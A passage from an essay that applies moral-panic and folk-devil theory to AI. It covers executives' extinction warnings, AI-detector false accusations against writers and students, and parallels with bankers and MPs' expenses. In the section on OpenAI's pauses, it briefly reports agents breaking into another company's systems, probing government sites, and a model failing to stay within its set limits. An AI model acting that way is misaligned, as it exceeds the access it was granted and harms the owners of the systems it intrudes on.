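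Alexander also objects that scaring people would be a stupid way to promote a product. Fast Company's report gives him some support, citing an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57 per cent of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But a company's warning might put off the general public and still impress an investor or the head of a large bank.

### A thousand employees and one chief executive

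In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. They said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" such work.

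The number of signatures makes a coordinated publicity stunt unlikely. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that many people inside the companies are "terrified". Some probably are, but the statement doesn't mention extinction, and he praises its drafters for wording that people with much milder worries could also accept. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee signed even though he thought pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

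Signing was also fairly safe. The Decoder lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, so leaders signed alongside staff. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask any company to slow down now. Many of them presumably own shares in their employer, and investors would be glad to hear the claim that it may soon automate research.

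Amodei's writing often mixes warnings with claims of progress. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he urges governments to act faster, and as part of that appeal he says that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislators may see that claim as a reason for urgency, but it may also encourage investors to buy shares.

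That month he also rejected the accusation of "doom marketing", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). His denial is little evidence that he is sincere, since a cynical person would also deny it.

In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between the companies, and international agreements. The essay fits what he said in 2017 about an arms race. It also fits Burry's theory, because a slowdown for everybody would leave Anthropic near the front.

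Anthropic had already proposed in June that the industry should be able to suspend development temporarily, provided no competitor took advantage of the pause. Daily Sabah calls this condition nearly impossible to meet any time soon, and Stop AI's members call such commitments empty words. But someone who truly feared a race would insist on the same condition, because stopping alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

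The offer to let in evaluators is more revealing, because outsiders with real access may discover things a company would rather keep quiet. ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. How much the commitment proves depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

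### When caution costs money

OpenAI has gone further than signing statements. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

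These decisions are much harder to explain as advertising, because a company that only wanted to look powerful could call its model frightening and then sell it. Each week of delay costs OpenAI money and gives competitors time to catch up, so the people in charge evidently thought something was wrong.

But the pauses may have been a response to a danger other than extinction. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a senator was investigating. A car manufacturer in a similar position would recall the car, whatever its directors thought about the future of humanity. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI took its agents' misbehaviour seriously, or at least the legal and commercial consequences, but they can't show whether Altman worries about human extinction.

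The pauses also count against the distraction theory, at least in this instance. By stopping work, OpenAI drew attention to a present harm it was responsible for.

### What the acid house promoters wanted

Businesses tried to profit from moral panics long before the AI panic, although Luccioni and LaCroix present it as a break with precedent. Garland describes some panics as engineered for commercial gain. He cites a 1995 account by the sociologists Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton of acid house, the electronic dance music that became popular in Britain in the late 1980s. In their account, record producers did everything they could to provoke a panic about ecstasy use at raves because it would bring them free publicity. Garland sees the same method throughout the history of rock music, from Elvis Presley to Marilyn Manson, where shocking older people is a way to attract younger ones.

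The case shows that someone connected with an alleged menace may welcome the alarm, and how much the press can contribute to it. Garland says that the mass media are typically the main drivers and beneficiaries of a moral panic, and newspapers benefit as much from a prediction that AI will kill everybody as from a drug craze.

The acid house promoters are a less helpful model for AI executives, however, because they needed other people to do the condemning. Tabloid outrage made the music exciting to teenagers precisely because it came from the sort of adult they wanted to annoy, whereas few people subscribe to a chatbot as an act of rebellion. The effect would also have been rather different if the record companies had warned that their own records might kill listeners.

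The promoters could also shock one group of people and sell records to another. AI companies want nearly everyone as a customer, including the people they frighten, and young people, who were the market for acid house, are among the most distrustful of AI executives. Some in AI have also asked for an international body to slow its development, while the record producers made no such request of the government about dance music.

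### A danger with no one to blame

People who warn about their own products help decide what the danger is, an influence the Mods never had. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this account, the threat is the technology and the race to build it, and the companies are caught in that race like everyone else. This may be accurate, but it also draws attention away from their choice to enter the race.

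Some critics treat the warnings as a further offence. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the predictions of extinction "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a technology. This reverses the usual quarrel over a folk devil, because the accused insist that their product could be lethal and the accuser replies that they have no evidence and are showing off. Jones condemns them for raising a false alarm rather than for building something lethal.

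The criticism can become impossible to answer when critics treat every concession as another trick. They say executives who warn of disaster are advertising and executives who say nothing are behaving like the tobacco companies. If executives delay a share sale, Burry calls that good business too. Serazio is suspicious of the companies without reasoning this way. He says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but allows that the risks may be real.

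Sincerity wouldn't protect the executives from hostility anyway. Amodei may believe what he wrote in his essay, and the essay may still raise the value of his company. A reader who comes away thinking that AI could kill their children has a stronger reason than any sceptic to ask why he is still building AI.

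## Does the blame also fall on people with little power?

Dario Amodei can answer his critics in an essay that newspapers around the world will report, but Kimberly Gasuras, a local journalist in Bucyrus, Ohio, couldn't get a reply to an email. In 2023 WritersAccess, a freelance platform she wrote for, warned her that the detection program Originality had flagged her work as AI-generated. Gasuras, a reporter for 24 years, says she doesn't use AI. A few months later the platform suspended her account, according to Gizmodo's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* (2024).

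Gasuras looks much more like Cohen's suitable enemy than any executive does. So do students whom universities suspect of cheating and, in a different way, Chinese people living in countries that see China as a rival in AI.

### How software accuses a student

College teachers in the United States estimate that nearly three quarters of students use AI to write papers or essays, according to College Board research cited in Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026). The figure is a guess by worried teachers, but it explains why universities wanted software that could identify those students.

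Many detectors look for predictable prose. A language model calculates how likely it would have been to produce each word in an essay. An essay with mostly predictable words has low "perplexity", and the detector treats it as probably machine-written. Other detectors learn patterns that distinguish human from machine text by training on large collections of both.

An AI detector gives the teacher a verdict and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts this with plagiarism software, which can show the passage that a student copied. The detector has no such evidence, so an innocent student has nothing specific to rebut.

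Human prose can be predictable to a language model for innocent reasons, such as a small vocabulary or the text's presence in the model's training data. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her own 2019 book, and a detector gave 98.7 per cent confidence that a machine had written it. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text tends to be unusually predictable to language models trained on it.

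The second reason led to the best-known finding about these tools. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The detectors wrongly classed more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors flagged far fewer of the revised essays, so a foreign student could have avoided a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise their work. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

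Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-detection software to universities, replied that its detector had significant bias of this kind only in texts under 300 words, which it advises customers not to test.

### Are the detectors better now?

Some AI detectors are much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two leading products, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any applicant could have used AI to write one. Both rarely labeled an essay as AI-written. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. Because applicants submit several essays, the chance of a false flag was also higher per applicant than per essay.

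Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, got much worse results from 13 detectors that researchers have made public. They tested academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, supplied by an editing company that employs one of the paper's three authors. One detector flagged every manuscript, another flagged almost none, and a third flagged a quarter. After a human editor polished the English, some detectors rated the same manuscripts more likely to be AI-written and others less likely, although the author and the content hadn't changed.

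This is good evidence that detectors respond to style. We can infer little from it about the risk to a typical student, because Park and colleagues didn't test Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, and no university would keep a detector that flagged everything. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their error rates don't show whether the bias found in 2023 persists.

NPR reports on another study, from June 2026, that compared four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram did best, detecting AI in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing. That figure measures how often a detector catches AI use, but an honest student needs to know how often it flags work written without AI.

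Even a small error rate can produce many accusations. When Turnitin launched its detector, it claimed a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023). Suppose a university has 10,000 students who each hand in ten essays a year and never use AI. At that rate, the software would flag 1,000 of their 100,000 essays every year. If the mistakes fell at random, about 956 students would come under suspicion. If the mistakes depended on how a student writes, the software would flag fewer students, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly, and each new flag would look like further proof.

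Turnitin later acknowledged a rate of 4 per cent, but ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes this as the rate for single sentences, so it can't be compared with a rate for whole essays. Turnitin warns universities not to punish a student on the detector's result alone.

Who gets accused also depends on whom teachers suspect. Defender Network, a news site for Black readers in Houston, cites a Common Sense Media report in which Black students were more than twice as likely as white or Latino students to face a false accusation. If that figure is based on the students' own accounts, it measures who feels wrongly accused, which can differ from who actually was.

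Luccioni and LaCroix point out that many universities advertise AI throughout the curriculum while punishing AI-assisted coursework as dishonesty. They think people caught up in the panic blame the moral decay of the young for a problem that comes from the universities' own inconsistency.

### Writers who can't prove a negative

Editors have reason to be suspicious. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023. So many of them were machine-written that its editor, Neil Clarke, had to temporarily stop accepting submissions. Some accusations are also easy to check, such as those about invented citations, which anyone can look up. In May 2026 readers discovered that a chatbot had invented some of the citations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's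 AI panic is here* (2026).

Far more often, people complain that something sounds like AI. Editors at The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, used to receive perhaps one such complaint a month and now receive several a day. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter for more than 20 years, told NPR that a prospective client rejected her after several AI detectors flagged her sample. The client says that experience and fit mattered more.

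Two novelists lost much bigger contracts in 2026. In March, Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers online accused her of using AI. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports that Ballard denies using it herself but says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier version did. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman treats this as a confession that AI had a role in the book. Ballard told *The New York Times* that her mental health was "at an all time low".

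In August, Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal worth over $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of his manuscript (KERA News, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, 2026). He denies it. His agents wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", but didn't say that he had used AI (People of Color in Tech, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on the writer, and few writers keep records that would satisfy a determined sceptic. Rachel Noorda, a publishing scholar, asks in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) how authors who didn't use AI will prove that their work is human.

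Suspicion can also spread to the people who judge the work. After critics accused a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, others accused Sharma Taylor, a Jamaican novelist and one of the judges, of using it to write her blurb for the story, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

Visual artists are under similar pressure. Luccioni and LaCroix describe video-game artists whose employers make them use AI tools but whose reputations depend on avoiding them. They cite a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of the artists polled disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all. In such a profession, an artist accused of using AI could lose the respect of nearly every colleague.

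### Do Black writers face more accusations?

Luccioni and LaCroix write that accusations of AI use have "disproportionately impacted Black and nonwhite authors". For this they cite two press articles, one by T.M. Brown about authors fighting back against detectors and one by Michelai Graham in *Ebony*, but they give no figures. Showing that the impact is disproportionate would require comparing the share of accused authors who are Black with the share of all comparable authors who are. They also cite the 2023 study of detectors, but it was about non-native English speakers, and most Black American novelists are native speakers.

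The claim seems to come mainly from several prominent cases. Falade notes that three Black authors won major deals in 2026 and later ran into trouble. Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI*, also notes that three accused novelists are all writers of colour, and reports complaints that white authors have admitted using AI without similar punishment. She sees a difficulty for the claim in the case of *Daggermouth*, written by one of the three, because its publisher stood by the author, though the book had already been printed and shipped. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, though they are enough to make people suspicious.

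Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, rejects the charge of racism against the detectors themselves. Chakrabarty, who studies AI and literature, says he knows of no research showing that the best current detectors are racially biased. His main example is Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer whose prize-winning 2026 story was suspected of involving AI. The detector Pangram classed two of his stories from before ChatGPT as entirely human, so his usual style evidently doesn't trigger it. Chakrabarty wonders whether Kundizeza had only used Grammarly, a writing aid that now includes generative AI, to edit the new story.

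This is a fair defence of one detector, but a perfectly accurate breathalyser can still catch mostly Black drivers if the police mostly stop Black drivers. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, argues that the double standard lies in how people choose whose novels to check and how publishers respond to the results. Her essay shows that publishers use AI freely themselves, which makes them look hypocritical, but it doesn't show that they treat white writers better. The racial claim is plausible but still needs to be tested by counting cases.

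### What colleagues think

Even a true report of AI use can damage a person's reputation. Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). People expected others to think them less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that participants rated employees who had help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring exercise with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

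In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the penalty was larger if the author was a woman or an older worker.

Criticism also depends on the type of task. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found that people were criticized much less for using AI for technical work than for social tasks, where using it suggested that they didn't care.

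A 9 per cent markdown is much milder than hatred. It could keep somebody from being promoted, but people make similar judgements about a colleague who leaves early. The penalty may also shrink as more people use AI, since in the hiring exercise it came from those who didn't. For now it gives workers a reason to hide their AI use, which makes it harder to tell honest denials from false ones. Jessica Reif told PsyPost that she began the research after employees at several organisations said they were reluctant to use AI because of how it would look.

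### China as the rival

China is often the villain in arguments about an AI race. Luccioni and LaCroix say that this talk overlaps with anti-Asian racism, and cite Kerry McInerney's 2024 article "Yellow Techno-Peril", about anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the AI arms race. Their example is a remark by the economist Tyler Cowen, who told *The New York Times* that Americans should start by asking whether the world is safer with America or China as the leading AI power.

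Cowen's remark is a poor example of racism because it compares two states. A person can fear the Chinese government's power without disliking Chinese people, some of whom emigrated to escape it.

To find out whether such language affects individuals, researchers would have to study how employers, universities, police and neighbours treat them, and whether that treatment gets worse when talk of an AI race increases. Studies of rhetoric alone can't answer this.

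Competition between states over technology has harmed individual scientists before. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began its China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of trade secrets and technology. Most of the people it charged were of Chinese heritage, and several cases against academics collapsed, including the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the programme a month later and conceded that it had contributed to a perception of bias. But the programme ended nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so the present talk of an AI race can't have caused it.

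### Is this concern about advanced AI?

Most of these disputes would make sense to somebody who had never heard of superintelligence. Students paid other people to write their essays long before chatbots, and readers have always resented authors who passed off someone else's work as their own. The offence is still dishonesty, but better AI increases suspicion because it makes both kinds of deception easier to carry out and harder to spot.

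Hostility towards the industry could still reach its customers. The University of Liverpool notes that many people object to AI on environmental or ethical grounds. A reader who hates what OpenAI does to artists or the climate may consider a novelist who uses ChatGPT complicit, and can punish the novelist much more easily than the company. The workplace experiments don't show this motive. Participants thought AI users were lazy and less able, the same things people say about anyone who has had too much help. But the researchers asked about diligence and competence, so they would probably have missed political anger.

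The argument about China is more directly about advanced AI, because it concerns who builds the most capable systems. But people usually use it to argue for developing AI faster, so it hardly counts as fear of the technology.

### The accused against the five tests

Workers who use AI don't meet most of the criteria for a folk devil. Colleagues stereotype them as lazy, but the condemnation is mild, and there is no recognisable figure for people to hate.

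Students are the clearest case of accused people with little power, because their university makes the accusation, judges it and sets the penalty. The moral charge is also serious, since Luccioni and LaCroix say people read student cheating as a sign of a generation's decline. But the student cheat is only partly recognisable, because a teacher needs software to pick one out. The stereotype is also odd for a folk devil, because teachers think most students cheat, whereas Cohen's folk devils looked abnormal beside a decent majority. Teachers who believe that three quarters of their students cheat can hardly regard cheats as outsiders.

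The Chinese state is recognisable and widely condemned, and in arguments about AI it stands for a larger fear of American decline. It is far too powerful to be a soft target. Chinese people abroad have much less power, and the China Initiative shows that officials can treat them as representatives of that state. There is no proof that people now condemn them because of AI.

Writers accused of using AI come closest to the original folk devils. Critics recognise them by details of style, much as people in 1964 recognised a Mod by a scooter. One sign Chakrabarty lists is a sentence that trails off into an extra phrase beginning with a word like "closing" or "darting", but human novelists wrote such sentences for centuries before AI. The label "AI-generated" can cover a book that a machine wrote, one that an acquaintance ran through a chatbot, and one whose author used AI to check the grammar.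 Publishers treat an accusation as a mark against the writer's character, and people also connect it with a wider loss of human ability. One of Global Voices' interviewees says that people feared in 2022 that humans would stop thinking, and now fear that humans can no longer be creative.

Writers have some defences. Ballard and Falade could both get a denial into a national newspaper, and the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* warns publishers that cancelling a contract solely because of an accusation or a detector result would breach it. But access to the press doesn't help much when the charge is hard to disprove. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has offered drafts, research and handwritten notes as proof that she wrote her novel herself, but a reader who has already decided against her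 could still reply that anyone can copy out a chatbot's notes by hand.

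## Have powerful people been folk devils before?

Students and freelance writers are easy to accuse because they have few ways to defend themselves. But the public has also turned on people with lawyers, fortunes and friends in government. Scholars of moral panic disagree about whether any of them became folk devils, most clearly in the case of the bankers blamed for the 2008 financial crisis.

### Cohen's good moral panics

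Cohen exposed an exaggerated alarm about teenagers, but he also thought people were not nearly alarmed enough about some other things. In his 2002 introduction, he complained that a footballer's injured ankle gets more coverage than a political massacre. He wanted to encourage "something like moral panics" about atrocities and to expose how people avoid facing them, for example by saying that nothing happened, that what happened was really something else, or that it wasn't so bad. He even suggested that campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions that had made the panic over the Mods and Rockers so successful, including exaggeration.

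In *Whose side were we on?*, Cohen (2011) argues that moral panics can be good or bad and that the people who study them have to take sides, though he admits that the ones they study are always bad. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, a survey of disputes in the field by David, Rohloff and colleagues, reports that Cohen extended the idea of a good panic to corporate crime, state crime, pollution, climate change and inequality between men and women. He also thought that moral entrepreneurs had become "more like us", meaning educated, liberal and anti-racist, so sociologists would naturally sympathise with them.

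The phrase "good moral panic" is awkward, because if a panic is an overreaction, a good one would be a case in which people are right to overreact. Cohen's idea makes more sense if "panic" means a sudden burst of headlines, speeches and demands for action, whatever the merits of the cause. Campaigns against torture can use all of these, and so can campaigns against scooters. But even a good cause is better off without exaggeration, because inflating the death toll of a massacre gives people who deny the massacre a real error to point to.

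### Critcher's narrower definition

Critcher considers a good moral panic a contradiction in terms. According to David and colleagues, he wants to reserve "moral panic" for cases in which elites misrepresent outsiders and underdogs, and so strengthen the existing order. Anger at the elite would need another name. This restriction usefully keeps attention on what Cohen found at the seaside, where magistrates and MPs magnified a small threat and then offered themselves as the remedy.

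Critcher also considers who makes money. He contrasts the alarm over gin in the eighteenth century, which led to eight acts of Parliament, with recent British headlines about binge drinking, which led to no new laws. Although the young drinkers had little power, the later campaign ran up against more powerful businesses that profited from selling them drinks late at night.

*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) summarises three explanations of moral panics that Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare. A panic might grow out of widespread public anxiety, an elite might engineer it to distract people from problems that it can't or won't solve, or it might come from interest groups in the middle ranks of society. Goode and Ben-Yehuda think that elites matter little and that the most effective panics combine public feeling with middle-class campaigning.

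This theory explains who starts a panic but leaves open whom the panic targets. Critcher's example of their approach is the American alarm about missing children in the 1980s, which the sociologist Joel Best studied. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children disappeared every year, and Congress passed two laws before journalists began to attack the figures. The villain in this panic was a psychopathic stranger, not a member of the elite. But if the public can start a panic without the elite's help, it could presumably start one about the elite.

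### The bankers

In 2008 the American market in risky home loans collapsed, and it emerged that much of the banking industry had relied on those loans as security. Governments rescued the banks, went deeply into debt and then cut spending on welfare. Millions of people lost their jobs. According to David and colleagues, most people blamed "greedy bankers", who had kept the profits from their bets and left the state to cover the losses.

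The most hated banker in Britain was Sir Fred Goodwin, who ran Royal Bank of Scotland until the government rescued it in October 2008. The bank lost £24 billion that year, and Goodwin left at 50 with a pension of about £700,000 a year. Before the crisis, according to *Public Myth and Metaphor* (2021), a study of how the British media covered bank leaders, journalists had ignored these leaders' faults and concentrated on their financial success.

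In February 2009 Goodwin and three other former bank bosses apologised to a committee of MPs, and *The Sun* called them "Scumbag Millionaires" on its front page. Harriet Harman, the deputy leader of the Labour Party, said Goodwin's pension might be enforceable in a court of law but not in the court of public opinion. In March, vandals broke windows at his house in Edinburgh and damaged a car. An anonymous message to the press said bank bosses should be in jail and that this was just the beginning.

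A week later protesters gathered in the City of London, the capital's financial district, for a summit of world leaders. Some firms advised their staff not to wear suits, which might identify them as bankers. But some City workers leaned out of their windows and waved ten-pound notes at the crowd.

Americans were just as angry. After AIG, an insurance company the government had rescued, paid $165 million in bonuses, Senator Charles Grassley suggested that its executives resign or kill themselves. He later said he hadn't meant it literally. The House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90 per cent, but the Senate never passed the bill. The journalist Matt Taibbi called the bank Goldman Sachs a "vampire squid" in *Rolling Stone*.

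The bankers' punishments were milder than the language used about them. Ruggiero's *Hypotheses on the Causes of Financial Crime* quotes the journalist Robert Kuttner, who wrote that none of the leading bankers whose fraudulent products caused the crash went to jail, and that prosecution "took a back seat to the stability of the system". This is broadly true of Britain and the United States, where the banks themselves paid most of the penalties. CrimeTalk's *Banking immoralities* gives the example of Citigroup, which had to pay $285 million for selling investors packages of bad debt while betting that the packages would fail. In Iceland, by contrast, the courts jailed more than twenty bankers, including the former chief executive of what had been the country's largest bank.

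Governments also changed the rules. In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation. Britain put a temporary 50 per cent tax on large bank bonuses, and the European Union later capped them. Since 2016, senior British bankers have risked up to seven years in prison if their reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. In 2012, more than three years after the rescue, Goodwin lost his knighthood. Alistair Darling, Chancellor of the Exchequer during the crisis, thought it tawdry to single out one man, and the head of the Institute of Directors warned of "anti-business hysteria".

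Resentment of bankers lasted for years after the 2008 financial crisis. Financial News' *‘It’s the bloody bankers again’* (2018) describes the reaction when about 200 former executives of Lehman Brothers, an American bank that collapsed in September 2008, planned a tenth-anniversary reunion in London. John McDonnell, Labour's shadow chancellor, called it "sickening", and hundreds of people complained on Twitter or rang a radio station. A few hundred complaints are weak evidence of what a whole country thought, but a reunion of executives from a bankrupt airline probably wouldn't have drawn the same anger.

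### Was it a moral panic?

According to David and colleagues, the sociologist Chris Jenks thinks bankers have joined the Mods, the Rockers and drug takers as folk devils. He also thinks outbreaks of indignation are now bound to be short, because people have become too individualistic to stay angry together about something that doesn't affect them personally. David and colleagues reply that people were already complaining about selfish individualism when the theory of moral panics was new. The banking crisis is a poor example of Jenks's point, because it did affect many people personally.

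Critcher disagrees with Jenks, arguing that bankers are too much a part of the established order to remain folk devils for long. But a moral panic can be brief. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require one to be volatile, and Cohen thought a "permanent moral panic" was a contradiction because panics die down on their own. The Mods and Rockers had all but vanished from public discussion by the time he published his book about them. If anything, the anger at bankers may have lasted too long to count as a moral panic, since people were still angry in 2018.

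Disproportion is a more serious difficulty. David and colleagues suggest that some scholars avoid calling the reaction to the banking crisis a panic because the crisis was real and enormous, and because the word sounds like debunking. Some people would say the public did not react strongly enough.

A reaction can be in proportion to a disaster and still be aimed at the wrong thing. Goodwin's pension was about 1/34,000 of what his bank had lost in a year. People had good reason to resent it, but it didn't cause the recession, and no bank became safer when he agreed to give up about half of it. Much of the anger at Goodwin was what Cohen calls "displaced", meaning that its target wasn't the real problem, even though anger at the banks was justified.

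One solution is to separate folk devils from moral panics, the two concepts in Cohen's title. Hayle (2013), in *Folk devils without moral panics*, questions whether they are as inseparable as most researchers assume. If they are separable, Goodwin could have been a folk devil even though the public was right to be alarmed about the banks. This fits the evidence well. But calling someone a folk devil would then no longer imply that anybody had exaggerated, which is a large part of what readers usually take the term to mean.

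### Why fraud rarely causes a panic

Levi (2009), in *Suite revenge?*, applies Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria to white-collar crime in general. He concludes that moral panics about it are hard to start and sustain because of slow investigations and trials, the risk of libel suits, and the way officials handle fraud. These obstacles affect each criterion somewhat differently.

Concern usually begins with an event. Everybody can see a smashed deckchair the next morning, but a fraud may stay hidden for years, and investigators may need several more to work out who did what. Few readers can picture a package of mortgage debts, and according to *The Media Construction of Financial White-Collar Crimes* (2006), the media prefer frauds that are short and easy to picture or that involve a celebrity.

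Hostility has to be directed at someone, but newspapers must be careful about naming a culprit who can afford to sue. When Levi was writing, an English newspaper that lost a libel case usually did so because it couldn't prove its story was true. Legal aid didn't cover libel, so a teenager at Margate could hardly have sued the *Daily Mirror*. Libel law protects individuals and companies but not whole professions, so no banker can sue over a headline that says bankers are greedy. Newspapers can therefore insult bankers as a group more easily than they can make a villain of a particular banker.

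People also struggle to reach a consensus about a crime when they disagree about whether one took place. Levi has written elsewhere that accused businesspeople give the press their own version of events, which are often more ambiguous than in other crimes, and may even try to win over investigative journalists. One of his examples is Asil Nadir, whose company Polly Peck collapsed in 1990. Nadir fled to northern Cyprus in 1993, saying that he wouldn't get a fair trial. He came back in 2010, and a jury convicted him of theft in 2012, when many newspaper readers would have been too young to remember the company.

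Nadir's case also shows why volatility is a problem. Anger can flare on the day a company fails, but the trial that might revive it comes long afterwards. Meanwhile officials try to calm people down. Levi finds that the state deals with fraud mainly by sharing data, compensating victims and regulating firms, because a fiercer reaction might harm the economy. When President Obama met the heads of the largest American banks in March 2009, he reportedly told them that his administration was all that stood between them and the pitchforks.

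Levi adds that the authorities occasionally stage a "symbolic degradation ceremony", a sociologist's term for a public ritual that strips somebody of their good name. The cancellation of Goodwin's knighthood, three years after Levi's article, closely fits this description. It punished Goodwin without imposing any penalty on the banking industry.

Disproportion is hard to establish because nobody knows how much fraud there is. In *Social Reactions to White-Collar Crimes and their Relationship to Economic Crises*, Levi (2011) warns against assuming that the crash produced the frauds that came to light during it. A recession exposes frauds that have been running for years, as it did with Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose scheme failed when worried investors asked for their money back. Levi also found that the crisis had changed reactions to some frauds, perhaps only temporarily, and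 that politicians around the world had typically played down fears of crime among the elite.

Levi's likely exceptions are identity fraud and investment fraud. Anyone with a bank card can imagine a stranger emptying their account, and readers pity the victims of investment fraud, such as pensioners who have lost their savings. Levi thinks a panic is especially likely where the public already has a folk devil to blame, such as an ethnic group or an organised crime network. This partly supports Critcher, since it suggests that a fraud causes most alarm when people can blame it on outsiders.

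Madoff was an insider who had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange. But he confessed almost at once, so newspapers didn't have to fear a libel case or wait for a long investigation. He was serving a 150-year sentence within seven months of his arrest.

Critcher cites Levi to support the claim that white-collar criminals are too powerful to be cast as villains. Levi's own conclusion is milder, that Cohen's ideas can still help explain how crimes "in the suites" differ from crimes on the streets, as long as scholars examine "panic", "folk devil" and "moral panic" separately.

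### The duck house

The other new folk devil on Jenks's list is the politician who fiddles his expenses. In May 2009 *The Daily Telegraph* began to publish details of British MPs' expense claims from leaked records. The obstacles that Levi describes barely applied, because the newspaper had the records and so didn't have to wait for an investigation and had little to fear from a libel court. The claims were also easy to picture. One MP's expenses included cleaning a moat, and another MP, Sir Peter Viggers, had asked for £1,645 for a floating duck house.

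The episode resembles the panic of 1964 more closely than the banking crisis does. Small sums caused immense outrage, and people took the claims as proof that the whole political class was corrupt, including the MPs who had claimed very little. Officials had refused to pay for the duck house, but it still became the symbol of the scandal, much as the boy with the imaginary chequebook became a symbol of the rich young hooligan.

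Politicians also suffered more than bankers did. The Speaker of the House of Commons resigned, Parliament created a new body to control expenses, and five former MPs and two members of the House of Lords went to prison for false claims. High office didn't make MPs strong in the public argument, because they depended on voters' good opinion and the *Telegraph* published its story a year before an election.

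The scandal could be a panic and still have a real basis. Some of the MPs had committed crimes, and the public was entitled to know how MPs spent its money. Cohen might well have called it a good moral panic.

### Imaginary crimes

People also believe false stories about the powerful. Many think that ruined bankers threw themselves out of windows after the Wall Street crash of 1929. According to Books and Ideas, an online review, the legend came from a comedian's joke, and only one such suicide took place. Unlike people who repeat that legend, QAnon believers accuse the powerful of crimes.

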